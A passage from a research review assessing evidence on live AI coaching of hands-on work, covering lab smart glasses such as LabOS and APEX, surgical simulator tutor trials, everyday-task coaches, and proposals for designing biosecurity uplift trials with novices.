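An AI coach that watched people work might have helped some of the novices who failed at the bench in the Active Site trial. The clearest public example of such a coach in a wet lab is LabOS, which a team led by Le Cong of Stanford University and Mengdi Wang of Princeton University described in October 2025 (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025, *LabOS*). LabOS includes software that plans experiments and analyses data, but only its smart glasses provide live coaching, by guiding a person through the physical work.

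To improve someone's results, a coach has to recognise what the person is doing and give the right advice in time and in a form the person can use. Researchers have mostly tested recognition, probably because they can do that with recordings, without volunteers.

### How LabOS works

LabOS starts from a written protocol, which the researcher supplies or the software generates. The glasses display it step by step over the wearer's view of the bench and stream video and audio to a server in the laboratory or the cloud. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the server passes a short clip, at four frames a second, to a vision-language model. The model compares the clip with the protocol and returns a short message, which might confirm a step, give the next one, or warn that the wearer has departed from the protocol. An app on the glasses presents the message as text or sound. The wearer can respond by voice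 or gesture instead of typing in laboratory gloves.

The glasses weigh less than 85 grams and run for more than two hours on a battery. The camera points wherever the wearer's head does.

The length of the clips limits how quickly LabOS can react. If a clip lasts 10 seconds, a mistake at the start reaches the model about 10 seconds later, and the wearer then waits for the reply. Cong and colleagues call the feedback real-time but don't report the total delay. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* opens with a scientist who reaches for the wrong tube and gets a warning before making the mistake. A system that works in clips that long would usually be too slow to give that warning. It could still catch a skipped step or an overlong wait before the next step makes the damage permanent.

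A protocol makes the model's task easier, because the model only has to detect departures from a known list of steps. But the coaching is then only as good as the protocol. Many of the novices in the Active Site trial had faulty plans for the DNA task, and a coach that compared their work with those plans would only have helped them follow the plans more accurately.

### Spotting mistakes on video

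Cong and colleagues built a test called LabSuperVision to find out whether existing models could follow bench work. Seven researchers wore smart glasses or used action cameras to record more than 200 sessions of their laboratory work (more than 240 by another count in the same paper), most of them 2 to 10 minutes long. Each session had a protocol written by an expert. Five experts then marked when each step began and ended, and labelled errors such as lapses in sterile technique, steps that didn't match the protocol, and wrong timing.

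The researchers asked four models to watch recordings and write out the procedure shown, and to find any departures from the protocol or errors in handling. Five experts graded the answers from 0 to 5, and GPT-5 graded them separately by the same rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at describing the procedure, with 2.86. Cosmos-Reason-1, an open model from NVIDIA, scored 2.24. Leading models, including Gemini and GPT-4o, scored only about 2 at spotting errors.

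The error score matters more for coaching, because a user who already has the protocol doesn't need a description of it. A model that summarises a session fairly well but misses the mistakes would be more useful for taking notes than for coaching. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness with cooking and household tasks.

It is hard to say how bad a score of 2 is. The experts graded the overall quality of an answer, so a 2 doesn't mean that the models caught two errors in every five. Cong and colleagues also give no score for a person doing the same tasks, and a human expert watching video from someone else's glasses would probably miss things too. The people in the recordings were working researchers. A beginner's mistakes could be easier to spot because they are larger, or harder because no protocol anticipates them.

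### A specialised model that scored above 90%

Cong and colleagues then trained their own model, starting from the open model Qwen-VL. They used LabSuperVision, FineBio, a public collection of annotated laboratory recordings, and JoVE, a library of videos of standard procedures. The model first learned from paired video and text. It then produced several answers to each prompt and received higher rewards for those that were accurate, safe, detailed and close to the experts' reasoning. The largest version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy on material held back from training, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on every measure the researchers used.

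This is a large improvement, but the test was close to the training material. The researchers used 80% of the data for training, 10% for checking progress and 10% for the final test, so the test material was new to the model but came from the same three collections. A tenth of LabSuperVision is only 20 to 24 sessions. Seven people made all the recordings, so a random split would almost certainly have put the same people, and often the same benches, in both the training and test sets. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers divided the data by session, person or laboratory. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do with someone it hadn't seen before in an unfamiliar room.

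*ExpStar* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) raises the same question. The team trained a model to give a spoken-style commentary on videos of experiments. They did make sure that no video supplied clips for both training and testing, and their model beat 14 general-purpose ones. But all the videos came from YouTube and Bilibili, a Chinese video site, and GPT-4o had helped write the reference answers for both training and testing. Some of the advantage probably came from learning the style of those answers. Special training very likely does help models follow laboratory video, but neither study shows how much of the gain would remain with test material from a different source.

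An accuracy figure also says little about how a coach would behave over an hour of work. Suppose a coach checks a beginner's watch repair every 10 seconds. That makes 360 checks in an hour, and perhaps four of them contain a mistake. If the coach is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a mistake, it will catch three or four of the four. It will also raise a false alarm in about a tenth of the other 356 checks:

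356 × 0.1 ≈ 36

About nine out of ten warnings would then be wrong, and most people would soon stop listening. A coach could avoid many false alarms by waiting until several checks agreed, but its warnings would come later. Cong and colleagues don't report separate rates for missed errors and false alarms. Their 90% figure may also refer to whole recordings, in which case the rate for short clips could be quite different.

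The model was also tested on recordings of two other pieces of real work. In one, it told correct from incorrect operations and identified two mistakes. In the other, it recognised each step, gave warnings and suggested what to do next. The results are encouraging, but two examples are far too few to give an error rate.

### A more recent test

The general-purpose models that Cong and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier. *LabOPBench* (October 2026), a test from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and partners, gives more recent results, although it covers chemistry and materials science and doesn't involve live work. Each of its 756 expert-written questions combines evidence from a laboratory with an account of the procedure so far, and the model must give a judgement in its own words. The eight models tested scored between 28.8% and 45.8%.

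On a set of 100 questions that people also answered, the strongest models beat the average undergraduate but not the average participant who had or was studying for a PhD. A model at that level would be a poor replacement for an expert, but it could still usefully coach a beginner who knows less than it does, provided that its wrong answers don't do more harm than its right ones do good.

Experts who examined the three leading models' answers found that the models mainly erred by misreading the evidence or by making decisions that conflicted with it. A better camera might reduce the misreading, but it wouldn't help a model that reads an image correctly and then makes the wrong recommendation.

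### From seeing a hazard to planning around it

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) examined this step from perception to action in laboratory safety. They filmed 164 tasks with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, and tested 33 models on the footage. Some questions were multiple-choice. Others required the model to list what was unsafe, explain the danger, and plan a safe course of action, which in the worst cases meant refusing the task. The researchers were interested in models that control robots, so the plans were for a robot to follow rather than advice to a person.

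GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score of any model in the freer part, 53.7 out of 100, compared with 87.3 for trained people. The gap was much smaller in the multiple-choice part, at 76.4 to 92.0. Multiple-choice results alone would also have made GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet look equally safe, since both scored 73.2, but in the freer part Claude scored 51.2 and GPT-4o only 41.7.

In the more dangerous scenes, people underestimated the risk 5.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best models on this measure, did so 22.9% of the time. A coach that made this mistake could endanger its user. That might make the AI less useful to someone with bad intentions, but it would also be a serious problem for students and professional scientists.

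The exact scores deserve some caution. GPT-5.2 generated many of the candidate tasks, which may have favoured it, though human experts set the safety criteria and people wrote the reference answers to the more open-ended questions. GPT-4o served as a judge and scored plans generously. It gave its own plans an average of 78.4 for whether they would work safely, but only 32.9% of them passed a stricter comparison with the experts' plans. Some of the plans that failed may have been safe in ways the experts hadn't thought of. But human plans scored about the same on both measures, so the stricter comparison can't have been very unfair.

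Part of the models' difficulty was visual. They tended to overlook transparent glassware and did better with sharper images. Close-up views from the robot's wrists helped more with small hazards than distant views did. Smart glasses film the bench from head height, so a coach that relies on them may lack those close-up views.

### Can AI show someone what to do?

The novices in the Active Site trial valued YouTube, and a coach that could show the next movement on the user's own bench might be even more useful. *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI video generators can make such demonstrations. Each of eight generators received a picture of a real workspace and a written instruction, and had to produce a short video of someone following the instruction. About half of the 204 tasks were single steps lasting around 4 seconds, and the rest were short sequences of around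 12 seconds.

Human judges gave the best generator, MiniMax H3, an overall score of 44.3 out of 100. Its videos looked convincing, and it scored about 95 for keeping objects consistent over time on both single steps and sequences. It scored lower for performing the right actions, with 70.9 on single steps and 63.8 on sequences. The most common faults across the generators were leaving out a step, changing the order, and acting on the wrong object.

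A film lost half its score if one essential element was missing, and all of it if two were. MiniMax H3's average completion scores imply that at most 52% of its single-step films and 44% of its longer ones contained everything essential. A person following the rest would have learned the procedure with something important missing or wrong.

An AI judge was more lenient than people were, especially towards the weaker generators, and gave one of them 22.1 overall where people gave it 3.0. A beginner might be as lenient as the AI judge, since the films look realistic and a beginner doesn't know what they should show. Fu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to follow the films at a bench, so their test doesn't measure how often people would notice a fault. For now, a recording of a real expert is a much safer guide than a generated film.

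### Did anyone get better results?

*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, argues that in industrial and laboratory work researchers should judge the glasses by completion time, rework, first-pass quality and workload, not just by recognition accuracy. Very little of the published evidence on LabOS covers work outcomes like these.

In the paper's main demonstration of the glasses, two researchers wore them during their own projects. In one experiment, LabOS monitored the work, gave guidance and could flag lapses. In another, it recorded an experienced researcher, and Cong and colleagues say the recording can be used to coach a novice. Elsewhere in the paper, junior scientists worked with guidance that LabOS had built from recordings of experts, and they scored more than 80% on the experiment's measure of success. Cong and colleagues don't say how many junior scientists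 took part, or how well similar people did without the glasses.

The Scientific American article makes a stronger claim, that junior scientists with one week of LabOS training got results virtually indistinguishable from those of experts. It quotes Cong as saying, "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor." The article appears to describe the same procedure as the preprint and cites no other study, but the preprint doesn't mention a week of training. Two other descriptions of LabOS add no new results on people. ICML's *LabOS*, the abstract of a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference, closely repeats the preprint's abstract. Stanford University's *Multi-modal AI Laboratory Intelligence Platform for Experiment Capture, Analysis, And Automation*, a page for companies interested in licensing the technology, lists only the preprint and gives the stage of development as "Lab Prototype".

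None of these sources describes a control group, so the week of training is hard to interpret. The trainees might have matched the experts after a week of ordinary teaching. They were junior scientists in working laboratories, and Jia and colleagues estimate that even a supervised beginner can learn manual techniques in days. Cong also leads the project, and it is unclear from the article whether he knew whose results he was looking at. Kourosh Darvish, a robotics researcher at the University of Toronto who was not involved in LabOS, told Scientific American that the work was promising but that the field needs shared standards for validating such systems.

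A Harvard-led team that works with microscopic devices instead of cells provides somewhat better evidence. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, a system the team built for a cleanroom, a very clean workshop where people make tiny structures on thin discs called wafers. The user wears mixed-reality goggles, which show the room through cameras and lay instructions over the picture. Experts first record themselves doing the work, and the researchers match each recording to the written steps. APEX can therefore base its guidance on what a real expert did, which avoids the faults Fu and colleagues found in generated films.

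The system divides the coaching among four AI components. One prepares the plan and the list of steps. Another describes each video frame, and a third uses those descriptions to work out which step the user has reached. The last keeps a record of the session, looks for errors and answers questions. All four run on ordinary Gemini models without special training, using a detailed plan and a memory of the session.

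Lin and colleagues compared experts, novices with APEX, and novices with only the operating manual. On an etching machine, novices with the manual often hesitated, did steps in the wrong order or failed to finish, while those with APEX worked about as productively as a typical experienced user in a single session. In a coating task, novices with APEX produced a film of the right thickness at the first attempt, while those with the manual either failed to produce a continuous film or missed the target thickness by a wide margin. A third task, printing fine patterns on wafers, gave similar results.

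These results come from actual work, and the comparison group makes them more informative than anything published about LabOS. However, Lin and colleagues don't report how many novices took part or whether they were assigned at random. If each group had only two or three people, differences in ability could explain much of the result. The novices with APEX also had better instructions than the others, including steps that experts had prepared for the task and guidance drawn from expert recordings. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of live feedback from that of a good checklist and demonstration. The team also has a commercial interest, since several members work for the company that supplied the goggles' software and its leader has co-founded three companies.

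Cleanroom work suits a coach with a camera because much of the difficulty lies in operating machines in the right order with the right settings, and the machines display many of those settings. APEX detected four kinds of error on the etching machine, including wrong settings and stopping too early, with an average accuracy of 96%. The researchers chose these errors in advance and ran five trials of each. A faulty hand movement, or cells that look slightly unhealthy, would probably be much harder to detect. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that sending data to models in the cloud adds delay, and that users have to keep turning to the machines so the goggles can read them, which may interrupt the work.

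APEX also caught mistakes by experienced users, such as entering the wrong power and time. Similarly, in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study about AI help with physical tasks, many working scientists described lapses of memory or attention during hands-on work. One imagined a camera-based assistant that would watch the things they lose track of when something else goes wrong. Another wanted to ask questions aloud anywhere in the laboratory without going to a computer. A camera may therefore help trained people more than their good hand technique would suggest, because skill doesn't prevent forgetfulness. The interviews show what scientists want, but they don't test whether an assistant would improve their work.

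The way the researchers built APEX also matters for safety testing. On average, it tracked the user's place in a procedure 51% more accurately than general-purpose models that had only a list of the steps and the current frame. Much of that gain must come from its plan and memory, since a single picture of someone at a machine can match several steps. A developer that tested a model on isolated laboratory images could therefore fail to elicit its full ability, and badly underestimate the coach that somebody else might build from it.

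However, the extra performance depended on experts who prepared the steps for particular machines and recorded themselves at work. LabOS also relied on expert recordings to guide the junior scientists. Someone who wanted to do harm, working alone at an unfamiliar bench with consumer glasses, would have no such expert to learn from. They would have to rely on a general-purpose model for that knowledge, and these models can be wrong. The Los Alamos volunteers' AI, for example, told them to press a red button that didn't exist.

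## Live AI coaching in surgery, ultrasound and assembly work

None of the public biology studies compares people with and without a live coach, so they can't show how much live coaching adds to hand skill. Researchers in other fields have come closer to measuring this. The best evidence comes from simulated brain surgery, where a group at McGill University has run several randomised trials of AI tutors with medical students. Studies of cooking, first aid and repair are smaller, but some use cameras and language models, as a laboratory coach would.

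### Brain surgery on a simulator

In the McGill trials, students remove a virtual brain tumour using two handles that push back as tissue would. One handle controls an aspirator, which sucks tissue away, and the other controls a pair of forceps. Students try to take out the whole tumour with little bleeding or damage to healthy tissue. The simulator records how the instruments move and how hard they press. Software trained on the performances of surgeons and students turns those readings into a score from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert) five times a second. Students do several five-minute practice operations, then a longer and more realistic one without help.

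The first of these trials, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), gave feedback only between attempts. The researchers randomly assigned 70 students to an AI tutor, an expert who watched their screen remotely, or no feedback. The AI tutor told students where they fell short, for example by pressing too hard, and showed them videos of good and bad technique. By the last practice operation, the average score was 0.14 in the AI group, −0.62 in the expert group and −0.56 in the group without feedback. On the realistic operation, the AI group scored 0.53 points higher than the expert group (95% interval 0.40 to 0.67).

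These numbers probably make the AI look better than it was. The same research group developed the scoring software, and the tutor trained students on closely related measurements. The human teachers didn't know what the AI was measuring. When experts rated videos of the realistic operation without knowing each student's group, they gave the AI group 4.63 out of 7, the expert group 4.40 and the untaught group 3.86. None of those differences was statistically significant. The raters also thought students with a human teacher handled their instruments clearly better than untaught students, although the software scored the two groups about the same.

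AI tutoring also changed students' technique in unplanned ways. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, compared the AI-taught and untaught students from that trial with 14 neurosurgeons. The AI had trained its students on four measurements, but another 52 changed among them and not among the untaught students. Some changes were good, including less damage to healthy tissue and steadier control of the instruments. But the AI-taught students moved their dominant hand more slowly than the surgeons did, and they removed the tumour more slowly than the untaught students. The gap in removal speed was about a third of the surgeons' average. The researchers tested 180 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so roughly nine might have changed by luck, far fewer than 52.

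A tutor that corrects only what it can measure may therefore make beginners careful but slow. That trade-off is reasonable for a surgical student but could be a bad one in laboratory work with a time limit.

### A tutor that speaks during the operation

Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, tested a live AI tutor. When a student's performance differed from the expert level by more than a set amount for at least a second, the software played one of six fixed spoken instructions. Of the 97 students, 33 had this tutor, 32 had a neurosurgery resident beside them, and 32 saw only their scores after each attempt. Between attempts, the AI group also watched short clips of their own mistakes, and the residents' students had five minutes of feedback from their teacher.

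On the last practice operation, the AI group scored 0.33 points higher than the students taught by residents and 0.27 higher than the students who saw only scores. On the realistic operation, without the tutor, the machine scores of the three groups did not differ significantly. But two experts who didn't know which group each student was in rated the AI group higher on that operation than the scores-only group (4.30 versus 3.47 out of 7) and about level with the students taught by residents (4.11). The two experts seldom gave the same mark, so their ratings are rough.

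Human teaching had side effects too. Students taught by residents pressed harder with the forceps than they had before being taught, and put healthy tissue at greater risk. Students taught by the live AI reported more distracting mental effort than those taught by residents, similar to the complaints about interruptions at Los Alamos.

The next trial, *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025), tested whether it matters who speaks. The same software detected the mistakes of all 87 students. In one group, the AI spoke its own instructions. In another, a resident read out the same words when the software raised an alert. In the third, a resident saw the alerts but chose what to say.

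On the last coached practice, the scripted group, whose residents read out the AI's words, scored 0.23 points higher than the group coached by the AI voice. The third group, whose resident chose what to say, did best on the realistic operation, scoring 0.20 points higher than the AI group and 0.18 higher than the scripted group. One resident taught everyone in the third group and two others taught the scripted group, so part of the difference may come from a better teacher. The third group also reported more negative emotions, such as fear and frustration, than the AI group.

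The table gives the AI tutor's lead over each alternative on the machine score. A negative number means that the AI did worse.

| Trial | AI tutor compared with | Last coached practice | Realistic operation, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlollahi and colleagues, 2022 (AI feedback between attempts) | Remote expert | +0.66 | +0.53 |
| Yilmaz and colleagues (live AI) | Resident in the room | +0.33 | +0.03, not significant |
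| Yilmaz and colleagues (live AI) | Scores after each attempt | +0.27 | +0.11, not significant |
| Giglio and colleagues (live AI) | Resident reading the AI's words | −0.23 | −0.03, not significant |
| Giglio and colleagues (live AI) | Resident using own words | −0.26 | −0.20 |

In both live trials, most students still scored on the novice side of the scale at the end. On the realistic operation, every group averaged below zero. The sessions lasted only 90 minutes, so the results are weak evidence of what weeks of coaching would do.

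For a surgical school, the last column matters most, because surgeons must eventually work without a tutor. But someone using AI to do a dangerous task could leave the coach running throughout, so performance with the coach on is more relevant for measuring uplift. On that measure, the live AI clearly beat written-style feedback given afterwards. Some of that lead may simply come from students following prompts, because the software prompted them about the same things it scored. When Giglio and colleagues had students repeat the practice operation once without help, the overall scores of the three groups no longer differed significantly.

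Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, pooled three trials with 281 students and found no significant difference in skill between AI and expert teaching. The pooled figure isn't very useful, because it includes the 2022 McGill trial, in which the AI gave no feedback during the operation, and leaves out Yilmaz and colleagues' trial, which did compare a live AI with an expert. Also, of the two trials that used the machine score, one favoured AI teaching and the other favoured expert teaching. The review adds only one trial to the McGill evidence, a 2025 study by Y. Sun and colleagues with 124 third-year students and a different AI tutor. Experts rated the AI-taught students 3.90 and the human-taught students 4.20, a difference that was not significant.

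A live AI tutor can improve a beginner's handwork within about an hour, at least while it is talking. The tutor did this with six stock phrases. Students needed only a few words when they were pressing too hard, not a full description of good technique. This weakens the strongest form of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, that beginners lack something words can't give them.

### Cooking, first aid and repair

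Coaches for everyday tasks work more like a laboratory coach would, because they have to understand a scene through a camera. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a coach built into a mixed-reality headset. It was given the steps of each task in advance, tracked which step the wearer had reached, and spoke up if a step came out of order or took too long. Twelve university students made tea and two snacks, and applied a tourniquet dressing to an arm or leg. They used the headset in some attempts, detailed paper instructions in others, and only a statement of the goal in the rest.

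On first attempts, people succeeded 70% of the time with the headset, 29% with paper and 20% with neither. The risk ratio for the headset against paper is about 2.4, far higher than any in Active Site's trial. But Bellos and colleagues don't report how many first attempts each percentage is based on, so the samples may be very small. The smallest numbers that fit are 7 successes out of 10 with the headset and 2 out of 7 with paper. If those were the true counts and the headset made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time.

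The headset made less difference to the overall error rate. People made a mistake on 16% of steps with the headset and 18% with paper. The headset may have prevented the few mistakes that ruin a task, such as leaving out an essential step, but done little to prevent the rest. Tasks also took longer with the headset, at a little over three minutes each compared with about two and a half with paper. Users rated the relevance of its answers at only 2.67 out of 5.

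Each person did the same task under all three conditions, in random order, so the researchers could look at what people retained. Those who used the headset first later succeeded 67% of the time without help, compared with 50% for those who started with paper. With so few people, this is only a hint that the headset helped them learn.

*Vid2Coach* (Huh, Ashutosh and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that turned cooking videos into spoken guidance for blind and low-vision cooks. The cooks wore smart glasses that streamed their work to Google's Gemini. The system extracted the steps from a video, added details that the narrator had left out, and worked out what each finished step should look like. It then told cooks how they were getting on, and they could ask questions aloud at any time.

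Eight people each cooked one unfamiliar recipe with *Vid2Coach* and another with the original video, its transcript and whatever tools they normally used, including apps that connect blind people to a sighted helper. They averaged 4.4 errors with the coach and 11.0 without it. Five finished with the coach and one without. The comparison was fairly demanding because the cooks could call a person for help, but that help was often of little use. Three cooks got no answer from a professional service, and one helper had to look up how to poach an egg and then phone his mother. The improvement with the coach is the largest in any of the studies of everyday tasks.

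The result probably overstates what a sighted beginner would gain, because sighted people can already watch the video and compare it with their own pan, which is much of what the coach did for these cooks. It is also unclear how much the camera contributed. The cooks rated the coach's instructions and its navigation between steps significantly better than those of their usual methods, but their ratings of the feedback on their progress did not differ significantly between the two. Clear, step-by-step voice instructions might have produced a good part of the benefit without a camera.

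Huh and colleagues used Gemini's fast streaming mode for simple requests, such as moving to the next step, and sent visual judgements to a slower model because the fast one was more likely to describe things that weren't there. Live AI coaching may therefore require a trade-off between speed and visual accuracy.

In *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026), an AI system talked 20 people through a robot repair in which the next step depended on what they had found. Of these, 95% finished, but the study had no group working without AI. The conversation took an average of 19.7 turns, when nine would have been enough, which the researchers attributed to slow speech recognition and fiddly electrical clips. People who did the exercise online needed 11.4 turns on average and trusted the system more. This comparison can't show that speech was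 the problem, because the online group did not have to handle any clips and the researchers may not have assigned people to the two versions at random.

Unprompted advice has had mixed results with real users. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which 16 people followed guidance that designers had written in advance but that appeared to come from a working AI. The system still missed some of what people did with their hands, which led to errors and made them confirm the same step again. In another study in the survey, an assistant that was more selective about when to offer help left people less frustrated but not significantly faster. *Pro²Assist* (2026), a paper on a system meant to help throughout a long task without being asked, notes that most earlier assistants for smart glasses avoid the problem by waiting for a question.

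### Tests of the coach without a learner

Much of the other published work measures the AI's accuracy rather than the user's performance. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded some of the most ambitious systems through its Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance programme. DARPA's *Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance* describes the goal as an assistant that sees and hears what the user does and gives feedback through speech and graphics in a headset, so that mechanics and medics can take on unfamiliar work with fewer errors. DARPA's *A New Generation of AI Assistants* (2023) presented early prototypes that helped people follow recipes, as a stand-in for tasks they had never done.

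MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated these prototypes independently over four weeks. Its staff deliberately performed wrong steps, or performed the right steps slightly wrong, and recorded whether each system detected the error. Marianne DeAngelus, who worked on the evaluation, called the results mixed. No system was best overall, and no error was detected by all of them. The tasks were making coffee, a mug cake and a rolled sandwich, in which mistakes are much easier to see than in most laboratory work. The evaluators then moved on to tourniquets, small engines and helicopter checks, but the laboratory's account gives no results for these.

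These prototypes are several years old and current models are much more capable, but newer accuracy tests also don't include learners. Chavan and Krüger (2026), in *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations*, built a system that learns how to take a computer apart by watching an expert who explains each action aloud. Tested on a recording of someone else doing the job, it chose a correct next step 76% of the time after one expert demonstration and 84% after four. They consider that good enough for advice that a worker is free to ignore. No published trial has yet had anyone follow the advice, and a beginner would find it harder than an experienced worker to spot the wrong suggestions, which were about one in six even after four demonstrations.

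*Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) deliberately had independent raters judge recordings instead of live sessions. The recordings showed its smart-glasses assistant and several commercial ones handling the same requests. This is a fair way to compare AI quality because a bad network connection can't spoil the result, but it is a poor way to estimate uplift because real users have to put up with slow replies and dropped connections.

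General-purpose models may also be bad at judging handwork. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably but Fail to Detect* (Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady, 2026), five trainee eye surgeons stitched a wound in pig tissue before and after a course, and such models rated photographs of the results. The ratings were consistent but did not reflect the improvement from training. The study used only ten photographs, but its result contrasts with that of the McGill tutor, which judged technique well because it had the exact force and position of each instrument.

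### Live help against typed help

To find out whether typed tests understate the risk, researchers would need to randomly assign people to typed or live help from the same AI on the same task. None of the studies described here did this. A brief search found no such trial, though one may exist.

Yilmaz and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of live timing. Their live tutor and their after-the-event scores used the same kinds of measurement, and students did better during practice when they heard corrections as they worked. But the live group also watched clips of its own mistakes between attempts, so the advantage can't be attributed to timing alone. Bellos and colleagues made a similar comparison, between a live coach and written instructions. Written instructions can't answer questions as a chatbot can, so the ability to ask questions could explain their result.

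Giglio and colleagues held the words constant, and students did better when a resident read out the AI's instructions than when the AI spoke them. The way advice reaches a learner can therefore change its effect even when the content stays the same, and a written test captures only the content. But since the AI's own voice was less effective, each step from text towards live conversation may not add more help.

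### How much of this applies to a wet lab?

The surgical trials relied on a coach with unusually good information. The simulator measured force and movement directly, and the software had learned from recordings of experts doing the same operation. A camera over a laboratory bench can't measure how hard someone is pressing. Zhao and colleagues also found that general-purpose models have trouble deciding when to speak, whereas the simulator's readings determined when the McGill tutor spoke. The trials are best read as evidence of what live correction can do once an AI can perceive the work accurately, not as evidence that current models can do so at a bench.

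Mistakes in surgery also show up quickly. A virtual vessel bleeds as soon as the student damages it. In Giglio and colleagues' study, the software assessed each student about 6,000 times over 20 minutes of coached practice. Badly handled cells, by contrast, may look fine for days. By the time the damage shows, the beginner and the coach may both be unable to tell which movement caused it.

Ultrasound is more like surgery in this respect. The image changes as soon as the user moves the probe, so guidance software can detect whether its last instruction worked and adjust the next one. If users without specialist training succeed, that would show that AI can guide a user's hand towards an image it recognises, but much laboratory work provides no such image.

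Even when a mistake takes days to show in the results, a human supervisor can immediately tell a student that they are holding something wrongly, because the supervisor already knows which habits cause trouble. An AI that had learned those habits could do the same. The delay mainly makes such an AI harder to build and check, since evidence of what went wrong takes days to collect instead of a fraction of a second. LabOS's developers avoided this delay by having experts label errors on video.

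The cooking and first-aid studies apply better to following a procedure than to other parts of laboratory work. Cooks and laboratory workers can both miss steps, do them out of order or misjudge when one is finished, and these mistakes are often visible on camera. Going by Jia and colleagues' learning times, a coach that kept track of the procedure could save a beginner weeks of practice. It would still need a correct procedure to work from, which Huh and colleagues' cooks had from a video.

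Live AI coaching is less reliable for quick actions. In tests by Huh and colleagues on footage from smart glasses, *Vid2Coach* classified every frame correctly for slow actions such as frying, but only 53% of frames for quick ones such as adding a cup of flour, because people looked away before the camera had a clear view of the result. An AI coach for bench work would have the same trouble whenever a small, fast movement left no visible result.

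## Published proposals for testing live, agentic and robotic help

Researchers have published several proposals for better tests of AI help in the laboratory, but few mention voice or video. The Los Alamos team, which had watched volunteers struggle with both, gives the most specific advice. None of the proposals discussed here calls for a trial that gives some beginners typed help and others live coaching from the same AI.

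### The Los Alamos criteria

Romero-Severson and colleagues think that choosing the task is the main technical difficulty in an uplift trial. They give five criteria, with the most important first:

1. A safe task involves no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake could produce any.
2. A resolving task is one that very few people, or none, can finish without AI, which leaves room for the AI to make a difference.
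3. A representative task resembles the work in the threat model, including the equipment that the imagined person would have.
4. A segmented task has separate parts, so someone who fails one part can still attempt the next.
5. An objective task has results that depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement.

Their own pilot broke two of these rules, since several controls finished and each day's work depended on success the day before.

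A task can also be too hard, as Active Site's core tasks were for nearly everyone, with or without AI. A hard task shows uplift only if the AI enables a fair number of people to complete it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that finding a task both resolving and representative would take an "immense investment" in trial runs. They suggest starting with a task that fits the threat model and adding obstacles that people would struggle to diagnose without AI, such as a time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples. This would take less investment, but if researchers pick obstacles that chatbots happen to spot well, the trial may find uplift that the original task would not have shown.

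They also advise researchers to record which medium people use to communicate with the AI and, if possible, what people type, say or show it. Such a record would have shown whether anyone in the Active Site trial spoke to a chatbot at the bench, but not whether doing so helped, because participants chose how to use the models. For the same reason, Active Site could not determine whether photos helped.

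Another of their proposals comes closest to a test of live coaching. A consortium might run one or more large trials to find out where AI helps beginners and where it doesn't. Researchers would then re-create those moments in video, sound and text and test each new model on them. This would be faster than running a new trial each time, since a trial can take months and even a change to the interface could alter the uplift. But a person in a re-created scene can't respond to advice. As in the tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the results would show whether a model detected a problem, but not whether a beginner would have done better work. Somebody would also have to run a large trial with voice and video first.

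### Description or statistical power?

Romero-Severson and colleagues propose recording the number and type of mistakes in each part of the task, ideally with several observers taking notes independently, rather than aiming for statistical significance. They give these observations the same weight as the success counts. They argue that a single unambiguous answer isn't needed because nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a single yes-or-no decision. But OpenAI and Anthropic both sort models into risk categories, so each has to decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

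*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* argues for large randomised trials, mainly because such trials in education, software development and political persuasion have often contradicted what tests of the models alone suggested. A randomised trial can also put limits on the size of an effect, and Active Site says its own trial gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

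These trials are difficult to run because they need many participants. If controls succeed as rarely as they did in Active Site's trial, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need more than 600 participants in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's trial had 153. Its paper suggests larger pilot studies to predict success rates better, or longer trials to give people more time to finish.

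As a rule of thumb for the size of the AI group, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing 1 by the probability that the imagined wrongdoer would stop using the AI after a failed attempt. For a very determined person with a 1% chance of stopping, the group would need at least 100 people, more than the 77 in Active Site's AI group.

The rule itself is hard to defend. How readily someone gives up is different from how often people succeed. Even if 1% of people using the AI did succeed, a group of 100 would include at least one success only about 63% of the time:

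1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A single success would also be weak evidence that the AI was responsible.

Some of the most useful findings from Active Site's trial came from the kind of detailed record that the Los Alamos team wants. Rodriguez and colleagues needed the laboratory notebooks to find out how many people had started work with the wrong plan. Researchers can keep detailed notes in a randomized trial too, though a small team may not have time to read them.

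### Righetti's five lessons

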